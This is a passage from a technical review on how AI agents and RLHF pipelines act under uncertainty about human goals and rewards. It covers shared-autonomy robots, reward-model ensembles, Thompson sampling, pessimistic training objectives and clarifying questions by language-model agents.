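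The alternative system predicted the most likely object and helped only with that one. It helped more as the hand got closer to an object, and not at all beyond a certain distance. In effect, it acted on the single most likely hypothesis but gave less help, or none, when that hypothesis was uncertain.

Ten people with robotics experience picked up each object once with each system. They were faster with the full-posterior robot (p = 0.006) and used the joysticks less (p = 0.021). Yet they tended to prefer the single-goal system, with an average rating of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (prefer the single-goal system) to 7 (prefer the full-posterior robot). With so few people, that preference wasn't statistically significant. One participant disliked feeling that the robot had a mind of its own, and people who preferred the single-goal system often pushed against the full-posterior robot's movements.

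Some of the gain in speed comes from helping earlier rather than from averaging. The full-posterior robot started helping immediately, while the single-goal robot waited until the hand was near an object. A robot that helped with the most likely object from the start might have reduced the difference in speed.

A sampling agent could have done almost as well here if it drew a new object at every control step. The robot's movement is roughly a weighted average of its movements for each object, so many small steps towards randomly drawn objects would add up to nearly the same path, with some jitter. An agent that kept its first draw would have steered firmly towards one object, often the wrong one. Frequent redrawing would work here because small arm movements can be averaged, but it stopped the assistant in the folder-sorting example from finishing anything, since a mix of two half-finished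 filing systems is worthless.

Javdani and colleagues' robot also uses a shortcut called hindsight optimisation, which assumes that the robot will know the user's goal at the next step, whatever it does now. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) describes this as the best case, so the estimated cost is never higher than the true cost of acting optimally. The shortcut makes planning fast, but it gives the robot no reason to seek information about that goal.

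That is harmless when the user is constantly moving a joystick, but on the shared drive it could leave the assistant stuck. Suppose waiting a day lowers the value of the outcome by 0.5 and asking lowers it by 1. An assistant that expects to know the right reading tomorrow, whether or not it asks, would value waiting at 9.5 − 0.5 = 9, asking at 8.5 and archiving at 7.1. It would wait, learn nothing, and make the same calculation the next day.

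### Terrain the designer never considered

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method for interpreting written reward functions in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer writes a reward function for a world of grass, dirt and targets, and the robot must then act in a world that also contains lava. To build its posterior, the robot can compute how it would behave in the original world under the written reward function and treat that behaviour as a set of demonstrations by the designer. It assumes a larger number of demonstrations when it has more confidence in the designer's skill.

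None of these demonstrations included lava, so the robot was unsure about it and cautiously went around it. A robot that took the written reward literally went straight through. In another example, two sensors that had agreed in training disagreed about some cells, which one read as grass and the other as the target. The literal robot headed for those cells, while the cautious one went to a target both sensors agreed on. The cautious robot also avoided lava in a harder version with no lava detector, using only raw sensor readings.

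This comparison shows the value of being uncertain, but not that averaging would have been enough. Suppose a straight route crosses five cells of lava and saves 2 points over a detour, and that lava is equally likely to be worth +3 or −3 per cell. A full-posterior agent would average these to zero and cross the lava to save the 2 points. A sampling agent would cross half the time, whenever it drew a reward function on which lava was good. An agent using a worst-case rule would value the straight route at 2 − 15 = −13 relative to the detour, and so take the detour.

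If lava is harmful, the sampling agent therefore does better than the full-posterior agent, though still badly. The main problem is a prior that treats unfamiliar terrain as equally likely to be good or bad. Once the probability that lava is harmful exceeds about 57%, the full-posterior agent also takes the detour. A designer who knows that strange terrain is usually dangerous can put that in the prior, and averaging will then take it into account. The worst-case rule works without this information, but it would avoid an unfamiliar footbridge for the same reason it avoids lava.

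### How much caution helps depends on the posterior

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a similar example with actual numbers. Their method, QVIRL, infers a posterior over reward functions from demonstrations. It first estimates a distribution over Q(s, a), the long-run value of taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards, and then recovers the reward from

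R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · E[max Q(s′, a′)]

where s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and γ is the discount factor. Working in this direction avoids having to solve a new planning problem for every candidate reward function, which limited many earlier methods to small worlds.

In a small grid world, the agent knows the reward on every tile except one. It sees a single demonstration that is consistent with either crossing that tile or avoiding it. An agent that plans for the mean reward crosses the tile, because crossing is worth 8.0 and going around is worth 5.2. If the agent subtracts two standard deviations from the mean, the value of crossing drops to 2.7, so the agent goes around.

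The drop of 5.3 implies a standard deviation of about 2.65 in the value of crossing. If the posterior is roughly normal, a sampling agent would cross about 85% of the time. The cautious agent switches routes once its penalty exceeds about 1.06 standard deviations, so its route depends heavily on how large a penalty someone chooses. Under this posterior, going around gives up 2.8 points on average to avoid a roughly 15% chance that crossing is worse. The example shows that the same posterior can support either route, but it doesn't show which route is wise.

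A larger, more informative test used 100 random grid worlds. Agents saw five short demonstrations and then planned either for the mean reward or for the average of the worst 10% of outcomes under their posterior. Bajgar and colleagues compared QVIRL with ValueWalk, a slow method that samples from the true posterior, and with AVRIL, an earlier fast method. A score of 0 matches random behaviour, and 100 is the best possible under the true reward function.

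| Source of the posterior | Planning rule | Score on the true reward | Score in the worst 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | Mean | 75.4 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk | Cautious | 75.8 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL | Mean | 70.8 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL | Cautious | 66.9 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL | Mean | −22.2 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL | Cautious | 36.7 | 14.0 |

With an accurate posterior, the choice of rule made little difference. With AVRIL's posterior, caution raised the true score by about 59 points. AVRIL was badly overconfident, and its 90% ranges contained the true reward only 52% of the time. These results fit the theoretical case for caution, which is strongest when an agent's probabilities are wrong. Bajgar and colleagues write that caution lowered the average return for all three methods, but in their results it raised AVRIL's.

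The truly optimal plan scored −4.1 in the worst 10% of cases because it didn't avoid places the demonstrations had never covered, so a very cautious agent would have rejected it.

The grid worlds also favour methods that use an accurate posterior, because Bajgar and colleagues gave the agents the same prior they had used to generate the rewards and told them how reliable the demonstrator was. An agent helping a real user would not have this information. In a separate test that varied the assumed reliability, agents with little data performed best when they assumed the demonstrator was less reliable than it really was.

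QVIRL also reached expert-level scores with few demonstrations in simulated lunar lander and motorway tasks. It scored close to a strong imitation method on two Atari games, where it learned from raw pixels. These results show that an agent can compute an approximate posterior in fairly large tasks. They provide little evidence about how the agent should use it, because the experiments didn't compare decision rules, only methods of learning from demonstrations. In the lunar lander, using the posterior to choose where to request another demonstration worked much better than choosing at random.

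### Averaging over more than 10⁴⁰⁰ houses

Three objects or a single unknown tile cover only a small part of what a person might want. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant to help someone build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Only the person can see the plan. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1.

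The assistant chooses its moves by tree search, which simulates many sequences of moves by both players and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. The reward for a simulated move depends on the hidden plan θ, so the search uses the average

Σ P(θ | history) · R(move; θ)

over all possible plans. Nobody could add up 10⁴⁰⁰ terms one by one, but the reward for a block depends only on what belongs in that location. A neural network therefore predicts the probability of each type of block at each location, which is enough to calculate the average. If stone belongs in an empty location with probability 0.7, placing it there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The network also predicts the person's next move, so the search can take account of what the assistant will learn from it. This makes the assistant an approximate version of a full-posterior agent that plans ahead.

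Sampling one house from the same network would be harder. Suppose the plan includes a stone wall of twenty blocks with probability 0.7, and otherwise leaves that space empty. An agent that sampled each location separately would get a complete wall only 0.7²⁰, or 0.08%, of the time, and would usually build a wall full of holes. To sample sensibly, it would need a network that could generate whole houses. Averaging doesn't need such a network because the points for separate blocks add up.

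Laidlaw and colleagues first compared their method, AssistanceZero, with PPO, a standard way to train agents by trial and error. A simulated person used 200 actions when building alone, 191 with the best PPO assistant and 158 with AssistanceZero. Both methods try to maximise expected reward without knowing the person's plan, so this was a test of training methods. PPO seems to have failed because most of its early attempts to place a block were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing.

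They then tried two assistants modelled on the way companies train language models. The pretrained one learned to predict a builder's next move, and the fine-tuned one also learned to copy a human assistant.

| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the simulated person | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
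| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The pretrained assistant is the closest of these tests' assistants to a sampling agent. Drawing a move from a good prediction of what the builder will do next is the same as drawing a house and doing what someone building that house would do. However, Laidlaw and colleagues strongly weighted the draws towards the most likely moves, so the assistant acted only when it was confident. It also made the moves a lone builder would make instead of looking for ways to help one. Its poor results are therefore weak evidence against sampling.

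Sixteen people then built a house under four conditions: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human helper. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when working alone. On average, they rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the human. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If someone removed one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove the others.

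This human test matters because the assistant had trained entirely with a simulated partner. Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight such partners, and those that planned almost perfectly produced the worst assistants. The partner that produced the best assistant combined planning with imitation of five people, recorded over 18 building sessions. The study can't show how the assistant would handle a small chance of permanent damage, because all the mistakes were minor. A wrong block loses one point and takes one move to remove.

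The trained assistant did just as well when its network chose moves directly, without tree search. The network had evidently learned to choose the moves that the search would have selected, so an agent may benefit from averaging during training even if it does no explicit averaging when it acts.

### When the robot misreads the person

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac compare two robots that both choose by expected value but interpret people's actions differently. In their example, two blocks are stacked and two remain. A tall structure needs one more block on top and one at the side, in either order, while a wide one needs both at the side. The person places a block, and then the robot places the last.

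In the example from the earlier discussion of deferring, a robot that assumes people act as if they were alone sees a person place a block at the side. It raises its probability that they want the wide structure only from 30% to 46%, and still builds the tall one. The other robot assumes that people think about how it will react. It reasons that someone who wanted the tall structure would place their block on top, because it can't misread that, so a block at the side must mean that they want the wide structure.

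The robot becomes more certain of the person's goal when it assumes that people choose more reliably, which is measured by β. With Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's payoffs, and a person who assumes the robot is moderately error-prone, a side block raises the probability of the wide structure from 30% to 49% at β = 1 and to 93% at β = 5. As β grows, the probability approaches 100% from any starting point. They also prove that this single round of reasoning is enough to find the best joint strategy in tasks where people can signal every goal without losing anything.

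The tests used a mathematical model of the person, so they don't show whether real people signal this way. We can use the example to work out what happens if they don't, assuming that people always make the best choice by their own standards and want the tall structure 70% of the time.

| Robot | Wrong structure if people act as if alone | Wrong structure if people signal |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes people act as if alone, uses the full posterior | 30% | 30% |
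| Assumes people act as if alone, samples a goal | 32% | 16% |
| Assumes people signal | 35% | 0% |

Sampling does 2 percentage points worse than acting on the full posterior when the robot's model of people is right, and 14 points better when it is wrong. This is a rare example of sampling giving useful protection against a bad model, because a robot that acts on the posterior makes the same mistake every time. Still, learning how people behave would help more than randomising. The robot that expects signals makes no mistakes with people who signal, but it does worst with people who don't.

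### Acting on one theory while using many to explore

Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, describe an agent that combines several rules. It learns to play unfamiliar video games from experience and from advice that earlier players wrote. Its hypotheses are small programs, each giving a possible set of rules and objectives. It weighs them by

P(theory | experience, advice) ∝ P(experience | theory) · P(advice | theory) · P(theory)

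For each theory, a language model estimates the probability that someone who believed it would write that advice. With only five kinds of object, there are more than 10²⁰ possible theories, so the agent tracks 20 candidates and keeps revising them.

The agent plans its moves using the single most likely theory, but when it chooses goals, it gives extra value to events about which the 20 candidate theories disagree. It also runs ten short simulations to check for possible deaths, and replans if it finds any. These simulations seem to use the same most likely theory as the plan. If so, they could miss a danger that only the other candidates predict.

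With ten lives per game, the agent solved all ten games in a typical run, while the typical human player solved nine. An agent that learned by trial and error without explicit theories completed no levels, and a language model acting alone never completed more than one level per game. Advice from human players cut the agent's median number of attempts from 2.5 to 1.25. Warnings also reduced deaths by 37% to 67% in four of the games, for people and the agent together. But after a false warning about harmless green blocks, the agent avoided them for its first three attempts.

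These results show that having explicit theories and planning with them helps, but Colas and colleagues didn't test whether planning with the most likely theory beats averaging over all 20 or drawing one at random.

Favouring actions whose scores disagree is reasonable in a game where a mistake loses one life out of ten, but it would be dangerous on the shared drive. The scores for deleting the files have a standard deviation of about 61 across the three readings, compared with 1.9 for archiving, so an agent that seeks disagreement would favour deleting them. An agent following a cautious rule would leave the files alone because of the same disagreement.

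### A robot that does sample

Thompson sampling has a practical use in robotics, where engineers adjust a machine to suit its user. *POLAR* (Tucker, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents software for tuning settings such as the walking pattern of an exoskeleton, a powered frame that moves a person's legs. The software draws several reward functions from its posterior and tries the best setting under each. The user then says which setting they prefer, and can also suggest changes or rate each one.

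In simulations, Thompson sampling tried more high-reward settings than a method that chose settings for the information they would provide. That method spread its trials more evenly while avoiding bad settings. Tucker and colleagues also compared both methods with random choice, but not with an agent that always tried the setting with the highest expected reward.

If that agent had to propose two settings at once and chose the best on average each time, it would propose the same one twice, and the user would have nothing to compare. Separate draws usually produce different proposals. A full-posterior agent could solve this by choosing the pair as a whole, taking into account what it would learn from the user's answer, but that requires more computation. When the user reacts to every trial and can easily go back to an earlier setting, sampling is an alternative that needs less computation.

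## Experiments with uncertain reward models in language-model training

Researchers can choose which of a language model's outputs to show human raters in much the same way as the exoskeleton software chose settings for its user to compare. But developers also have to decide what to train the finished model for, and sampling is much less suitable for that decision.

### How comparisons become training

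Developers usually train a language model on human preferences in two steps, which *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) sets out. They first collect comparisons, in which a rater sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one, and fit a reward model to predict these choices. If r(y) is the reward model's score for response y, the usual formula is

P(rater prefers y to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y)))

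This is the model of error-prone choice from earlier sections, applied to two options. Developers then adjust the language model to maximise

(average score of its responses) − β · (distance from the starting model)

Here β sets the penalty's strength. The distance is the average of log(π/π₀), where π and π₀ are the probabilities the new and starting models give to a response.

The penalty matters because raters have mostly compared responses that the starting model tends to give. Scores for other responses may be badly wrong, and training tends to favor responses whose scores are too high. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, describe the penalty as a form of pessimism about unfamiliar responses. It is blunt because its strength doesn't depend on how reliable a particular score is.

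Training on one reward model treats a single hypothesis about human values as true, much as an agent does when it acts only on the most likely hypothesis. Any other decision rule needs an approximate posterior over the hypotheses.

### Ensembles as an approximate posterior

The most common way to approximate the posterior is with an ensemble, a group of reward models trained on the same comparisons but from different random starting weights. Each member fits the raters' choices about equally well, so each can count as one draw from the posterior. The average of their scores estimates the posterior mean, and the spread estimates the uncertainty. Training a whole network for each member takes a lot of compute, so many researchers freeze one language model and train only a small "head" for each member, which turns the frozen network's internal summary of a response into a score.

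A Bayesian last layer uses a single head with a probability distribution over its weights. If z is the frozen network's summary of a response, written as a list of numbers, the standard deviation of the score is

√(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

The matrix H sums the differences between the summaries of preferred and rejected responses, so uncertainty is low for responses that vary in ways the raters have often compared.

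*RewardUQ* (2026) compared two kinds of ensemble, a Bayesian last layer, and a method that randomly switches off parts of a network, using language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. No method was consistently best. The starting network mattered more than the choice of method, and methods that kept it frozen worked much better if it had already learned to score responses. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

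Disagreement within an ensemble can also be meaningless. Comparisons depend only on differences between scores, so one reward model could score every response five points higher than another and still predict the same choices. An agent would have no reason to penalise that disagreement. The ensembles in *RewardUQ* limit this problem by keeping scores centred near zero. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, checked for it in an ensemble of ten reward models. They found that the models also disagreed substantially about the difference in score between good and bad responses, so constant shifts couldn't explain all the disagreement.

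### Double Thompson sampling

An agent that learns from raters must choose two responses for each comparison. An early method, in *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models* (2023), draws one model from an ensemble and has it write both. Double Thompson sampling makes a separate draw for each response. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues implemented it in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024).

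The language model writes 100 candidate responses to a prompt. The agent draws one of ten reward models at random and picks the candidate with the highest score. It then picks a second candidate the same way, drawing again if it gets the same one. After thirty failed attempts, it picks the second candidate at random. A rater chooses between the two responses, and the agent updates all ten reward models. Each comparison is therefore usually between the highest-scoring responses under two plausible reward functions, so the rater's choice helps to show which function is wrong.

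Dwaracherla and colleagues tested double Thompson sampling with Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, and a simulated rater based on the larger Gemini Pro. They compared it with the ordinary way of collecting training data, which is to show raters two random responses. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many comparisons to match the performance that the ordinary method reached with 30,000.

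The best method without uncertainty estimates favoured responses that scored well under a single reward model, and it needed far more comparisons than double Thompson sampling. For one prompt, the simulated rater preferred one of two responses 57.5% of the time. At some points both agents wrongly favoured the other. The Thompson sampling agent remained uncertain and eventually corrected its mistake, but the agent with a single reward model was still wrong after 40,000 comparisons.

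Another agent always chose the two responses whose comparison was most uncertain. It learned quickly at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that this agent kept gathering information about responses it already had good reason to reject.

### Live users and paid raters

Whether both responses need to be good depends on who reads them. Liu and colleagues distinguish between a chatbot that sometimes asks its users to compare two answers and a company that pays raters to do so. A bad answer leaves users without the help they wanted, but paid raters lose nothing by reading one, and the company only wants to learn as much as possible from each comparison.

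Liu and colleagues propose double Thompson sampling for live users. For paid raters, they use Thompson sampling to draw only the first response, then choose as the second the candidate whose chance of beating the first is most uncertain under the ensemble. They also tested a rule that picks the most uncertain pair of responses regardless of quality.

Double Thompson sampling gave the best responses during data gathering, and the rule that ignored quality gave the worst. The ranking was different for the trained models. The rule for paid raters produced the best model, followed by the rule that ignored quality. Double Thompson sampling improved the model more slowly than either because its two responses were often similarly good, so the model learned less from comparing them.

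The main experiments trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise text. The rule for paid raters needed only a fifth to a half as many comparisons as choosing pairs at random. The rater was again simulated, this time by another reward model.

### Theory and results since 2025

*Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (Feng and Fu, 2025) extends the regret guarantees to multi-step tasks where the only feedback is which of two attempts a person preferred. Its regret measure counts the shortfall of both attempts, which suits live users better than paid raters. Regret grows as the square root of the number of comparisons, times factors that depend on task length and the complexity of the hypotheses. Feng and Fu also find that comparing an attempt from a newly sampled plan with one from an older plan balances learning and performance.

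The guarantee assumes that the model class contains the true reward function (realizability) and that samples come from the exact posterior. As Liu and colleagues note, nobody can compute that posterior for a reward model the size of a language model, so practical systems sample from an ensemble instead. The theorem therefore supports the general approach but gives little indication of how well a ten-member ensemble will work.

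In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report a larger gain than the 2024 experiments found, using information-directed exploration instead of double Thompson sampling. This method uses an ensemble's uncertainty to choose which responses the rater compares. They update the reward model and a nine-billion-parameter language model after every batch of 64 comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the language model matched one trained in the ordinary way on 200,000. They project that a million comparisons with their method would be as effective as a billion with ordinary training.

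That projection goes far beyond their data, which came from a simulated rater and 200,000 training prompts. The tenfold gain also can't be attributed to exploration alone. Besides choosing comparisons differently, they updated both models continually and added a small constant to the training signal, which stopped performance from collapsing.

### Optimistic bonuses

Agents can also explore by adding a bonus to the scores of unfamiliar responses, as upper-confidence rules do in bandit problems. Several methods train the reward model both to fit the raters' choices and to maximize the highest achievable value of the training objective. This is meant to raise scores where no data contradict them.

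Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that this bonus has no effect under the usual penalty on distance from the starting model. Raising all the reward model's scores by the same amount increases the bonus without changing how well the reward model fits the comparisons or which responses the language model favours. For some other ways of measuring distance, the bonus even favours responses that the starting model already gives often. Earlier methods worked to some extent because their code used approximations that departed from the theory.

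The corrected bonus rewards the language model for giving the starting model's usual responses less often, which moves probability towards rarer ones. With the usual distance penalty, three versions of the bonus raised one model's win rate against its starting version from 78.4% to between 79.7% and 81.0%, and another model's from 73.1% to between 74.3% and 75.0%. The best earlier bonuses reached 79.7% and 74.2%, so the improvement over them was small.

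The gains were larger in mathematics, where Li and colleagues trained a model on 12,000 problems it hadn't solved in two attempts. With sixteen attempts per problem, the average share solved across three benchmarks rose from 56.9% to about 62%. A program could check every answer in training, so a strange attempt did almost no harm. However, the starting model may rarely give a response because it is bad, so rarity doesn't always mean that a response's quality is uncertain.

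### What to train the finished model for

Suppose three equally credible reward models score two possible outputs. Output A gets 9, 9 and 0, and output B gets 5 from each.

| Rule | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 6 | 5 | A |
| Score under one sampled model | 9, 9 or 0 | 5 | A two times in three |
| Mean minus half the standard deviation | 3.9 | 5 | B |
| Lowest score | 0 | 5 | B |

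The standard deviation of A's scores is about 4.2, so a penalty of half a standard deviation subtracts 2.1 from the mean. Some researchers divide by one less than the number of models when they calculate the standard deviation, which would lower A's value to 3.4, but the choice is B either way. If we divide by the number of models, any penalty above about 0.24 standard deviations switches the choice from A to B.

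In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues show that the mean, the lowest score and a penalty on variance all come from one formula. They replace the score of a response with

−β · log E[exp(−r/β)]

where E is the average over the posterior. The formula gives the value of the response if an adversary could make low scores more probable but had to pay for changing the probabilities. When β is very large, changes cost too much and the result is the mean. When β is close to zero, they are almost free and the result is the lowest score. If the posterior is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes

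μ − σ²/(2β)

Hahami and colleagues suggest using the same β as in the distance penalty, which leaves developers with one fewer number to choose.

In the example, the full formula ranks B above A when β is below about 9.7, while the version for normal distributions switches at 9. At β = 1, the full formula gives A a value of 1.1, but the normal version gives −3, which is below any score in the ensemble. Hahami and colleagues point out this flaw but still recommend the normal version for small ensembles, because the full formula is sensitive to a single low score. With five members, though, the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71%. Their paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show which rule produces better models.

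Reversing both minus signs in the formula makes uncertainty raise a score. At β = 1, output A would then score 8.6. A developer could therefore use the same ensemble optimistically to choose what raters see and pessimistically to train the finished model.

### Results from penalising disagreement

Banerjee and colleagues focus on the risk that training makes a model worse than it was at the start. They don't subtract the disagreement from the score directly. Instead, they make the distance penalty stronger for responses on which the reward models disagree, and maximise the average of

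r̂ − σ² · log(π/π₀)

where r̂ is the estimated score and σ² its variance. The language model can move freely towards responses with reliable scores but stays closer to its starting behaviour elsewhere.

In their three-action illustration, the worst action has the least reliable score. A policy that ignored this unreliability did worse than choosing at random in 39% of simulations, compared with 0.15% for a policy that took it into account. They also prove that, in a simplified version of the problem, the risk of ending up with a worse model than the starting one is never higher with the new method. The proof assumes that errors in the scores are independent across responses and average zero.

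Their formula for the best policy appears to contain a mistake. It multiplies each starting probability by exp(r̂/(βσ²)), where β now sets the overall strength of the penalty. Under that formula, adding the same number to every score would change the policy, although such a shift has no meaning. Solving the problem directly gives (r̂ − μ)/(βσ²) in the exponent, up to a constant, with μ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1, which cancels the shift. The apparent mistake doesn't affect the experiments, which optimise the objective directly.

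Banerjee and colleagues trained each language model eighty times with the ordinary method and eighty times with their own. The table gives the share of runs that ended up worse than the starting model.

| Language model | Source of scores | Ordinary training | Stronger penalty under disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Ensemble of ten | 29% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48% | 41% |
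| Mistral 7B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | DeepSeek-V3 | 18% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 29% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 24% |

The average true score was about the same with both methods, so the benefit came from less variation between runs. Only four of the seven reductions in variation are convincing. Banerjee and colleagues report all seven as statistically significant, but a standard test with eighty runs per group gives p-values of around 0.2 for the three smallest.

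Only the GPT-2 experiment used an ensemble, and it judged the results with a separate, larger reward model. In the other six experiments, a language model gave each text a range of scores for aesthetic value. Training used a random number from that range, and testing used the midpoint as the true score. The errors were therefore centred on the true score by design, and allowing for variance should work best in that case.

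The comparison also does not show how much of the benefit comes from disagreement. Ordinary training gave the distance penalty a weight of 1, while the new method used σ², which was typically above 3 when the researchers measured the GPT-2 ensemble on benchmark responses. A stronger penalty on every response might also have reduced the variation. Separating these effects would require comparing the method with a uniform penalty of the same average strength.

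### Errors that every reward model shares

None of these rules can detect a mistake that all the reward models make. Suppose a third output, C, is long and confident but wrong, and all three reward models have learned to favour long answers. Each model scores it 8, although a careful reader would give it 2. The mean, the sampled score, the lowest score and the score with a disagreement penalty are all 8, so every rule prefers C to B.

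The members of an ensemble are likely to share errors because they learn from the same comparisons. If the raters preferred long answers, every member will learn to prefer them too. In the ensembles of Dwaracherla and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Banerjee and colleagues, the members also share a single frozen network. Each member of Banerjee and colleagues' ensemble has only 2,048 trainable parameters of its own. If the frozen network's representation of a response leaves out whether its claims are true, no member can recover that information.

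Hahami and colleagues cite 2024 work by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, which found that members of an ensemble can share the same failures. These shared failures are another instance of the realizability problem. Taking the lowest score sometimes did worse than taking the mean when the ensemble was too small or its members too similar. Taking the lowest score discards the other members' scores, and an ensemble of similar models offers little protection in return.

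### Sampling with and without a reviewer

Sampling suits data gathering because a rater sees the output before it has any effect, and the rater's answer improves the posterior. Suppose a rater compares outputs A and B from the earlier example. By the formula for raters' choices, a rater whose preferences match either of the first two reward models would pick B about 2% of the time, and one whose preferences match the third would pick it 99% of the time. If all three models start out equally likely, a single vote for B raises the probability of the third to about 97%, while a vote for A lowers it to about 0.3%. One comparison therefore nearly settles whether A deserves 9 or 0, and if it deserves 0, the only harm is that a rater has read a bad response.

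Researchers generally stop sampling reward models when they train the final language model. Asghari and colleagues use the ensemble's uncertainty to choose comparisons but train the language model on a single estimate of the reward. Liu and colleagues train partly on labels from randomly drawn ensemble members, but over thousands of examples these draws mix the preferences of all the members. If a developer drew one reward model at random and trained only on that, the draw would affect every user for as long as the language model was in use.

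An agent that acts without review loses both the protection review offers and the chance to learn from it. If it samples a reward model, there is a 22% chance that it produces A when A is worth 0, compared with 33% for a full-posterior agent, which chooses by the mean. But the sampling agent ignores the size of the loss, as it did in the shared-drive example. If the third model scored A at −100, only the full-posterior agent would change its choice, switching to B.

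That protection depends on scores that reflect how bad an outcome is, which comparisons don't reliably provide. If 999 raters in 1,000 would reject a response, the usual formula puts it about 6.9 points below the alternative, whether the fault is a rude phrase or advice that could kill someone. Averaging such scores may therefore give rare disasters far too little weight. A developer who wants an agent to act alone needs separate information about how severe a harm would be, or a separate limit on its probability.

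Review also protects people only from mistakes that the reviewer can recognise. The assistant with the shared drive could safely use double Thompson sampling to draft two plans, one to delete the old files and one to archive them, and carry out only the plan the user chose. A user who still needed the files would choose to archive them, but a user who wanted the space back and didn't know about the retention rules would approve the deletion, and the assistant would delete the legal records.

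## How language-model agents handle ambiguous instructions

When a user asks an assistant to "clear up" a shared drive, the assistant may have only those words to act on. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified if its wording and context together don't settle which actions the user wants. If the context included the organisation's retention rules, the assistant would know whether the files were legal records.

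A language model given an ambiguous instruction can settle on one reading, hedge by covering several, or ask what the user meant. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues illustrate the first two with models' answers when asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. GPT-5.4-mini named only the actor in the 1947 film. Claude Haiku 4.5 added the 1994 remake, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed four versions.

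Models often don't ask for clarification when they should. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, report that models tend to settle on one reading and answer confidently. When prompted to ask, the models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to help. The paper instead trains a model by rewarding each question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) similarly scores a question by how far the reply shifts the model's probabilities towards the user's true goal. Neither measure depends on how much harm a wrong action would do, so a question about folder names could score as high as one about legal records.

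### An assistant that calculates whether to ask

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' system, REVOIR, does consider consequences. It uses the small weighted set of intents described earlier, with up to five for question answering. A language model rates how well each intent fits the conversation from 0 to 10, and each rating's share of the total becomes that intent's weight. The model then drafts an answer and rates it under each intent. The value of acting is the weighted average of these ratings minus the cost of acting.

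For each possible intent, REVOIR simulates the user's reply to a question, updates the weights on the intents, and estimates how good its next answer would be. It averages these estimates, subtracts a penalty for the exchange, and asks the question only if the result is higher than the value of acting without asking.

Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.7 to the 1947 film and 0.3 to the remake. An answer about one film scores 1 if that is the right film and 0 otherwise, while an answer covering both scores 0.9 either way. Naming only the 1947 actor has an expected score of 0.7, and naming both actors scores 0.9. Asking first scores 1 minus a penalty for asking, so it is the best choice only if the penalty is less than 0.1.

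The first test used 2,000 ambiguous questions, with language models playing the user and grading the answers from 0 to 1. The baselines included ReAct, a common method in which an agent writes out its reasoning before each action. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, answering directly scored 0.495, and an agent that knew the right answer scored 0.619. ReAct scored 0.541 with 3.8 questions per conversation. REVOIR scored 0.537 with 1.9 questions, or 0.553 with 5.6 when long messages were penalized less. These differences are small. A method that voted among twenty ReAct samples scored 0.564, but it used more than three times as much text as REVOIR. With two larger models, REVOIR scored higher than every version of ReAct.

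Ordinary agents didn't ask more questions when they reasoned more. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran ReAct on GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort and found that it asked very few questions at any level above "low". Its answers improved only slightly and unsteadily with more effort. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the model used the extra reasoning to improve its answer, not to consider whether it needed more information.

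When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite used more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers beat every method that could ask questions. These answers often hedged by covering several readings of the instruction, which worked surprisingly well, though the grading didn't penalise length. A full-posterior agent would also choose a good compromise like this, but many tasks don't have one.

In another version, the user could correct a wrong answer. REVOIR asked fewer questions in this version, and the total number of questions and corrections also fell, except at the smallest word allowance. With ReAct, the total rose from 3.8 to 5.1. Relying on corrections makes sense when the user can fix a mistake with one more message, but it wouldn't help a user whose files the assistant had already deleted.

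### Preferences about breakfast

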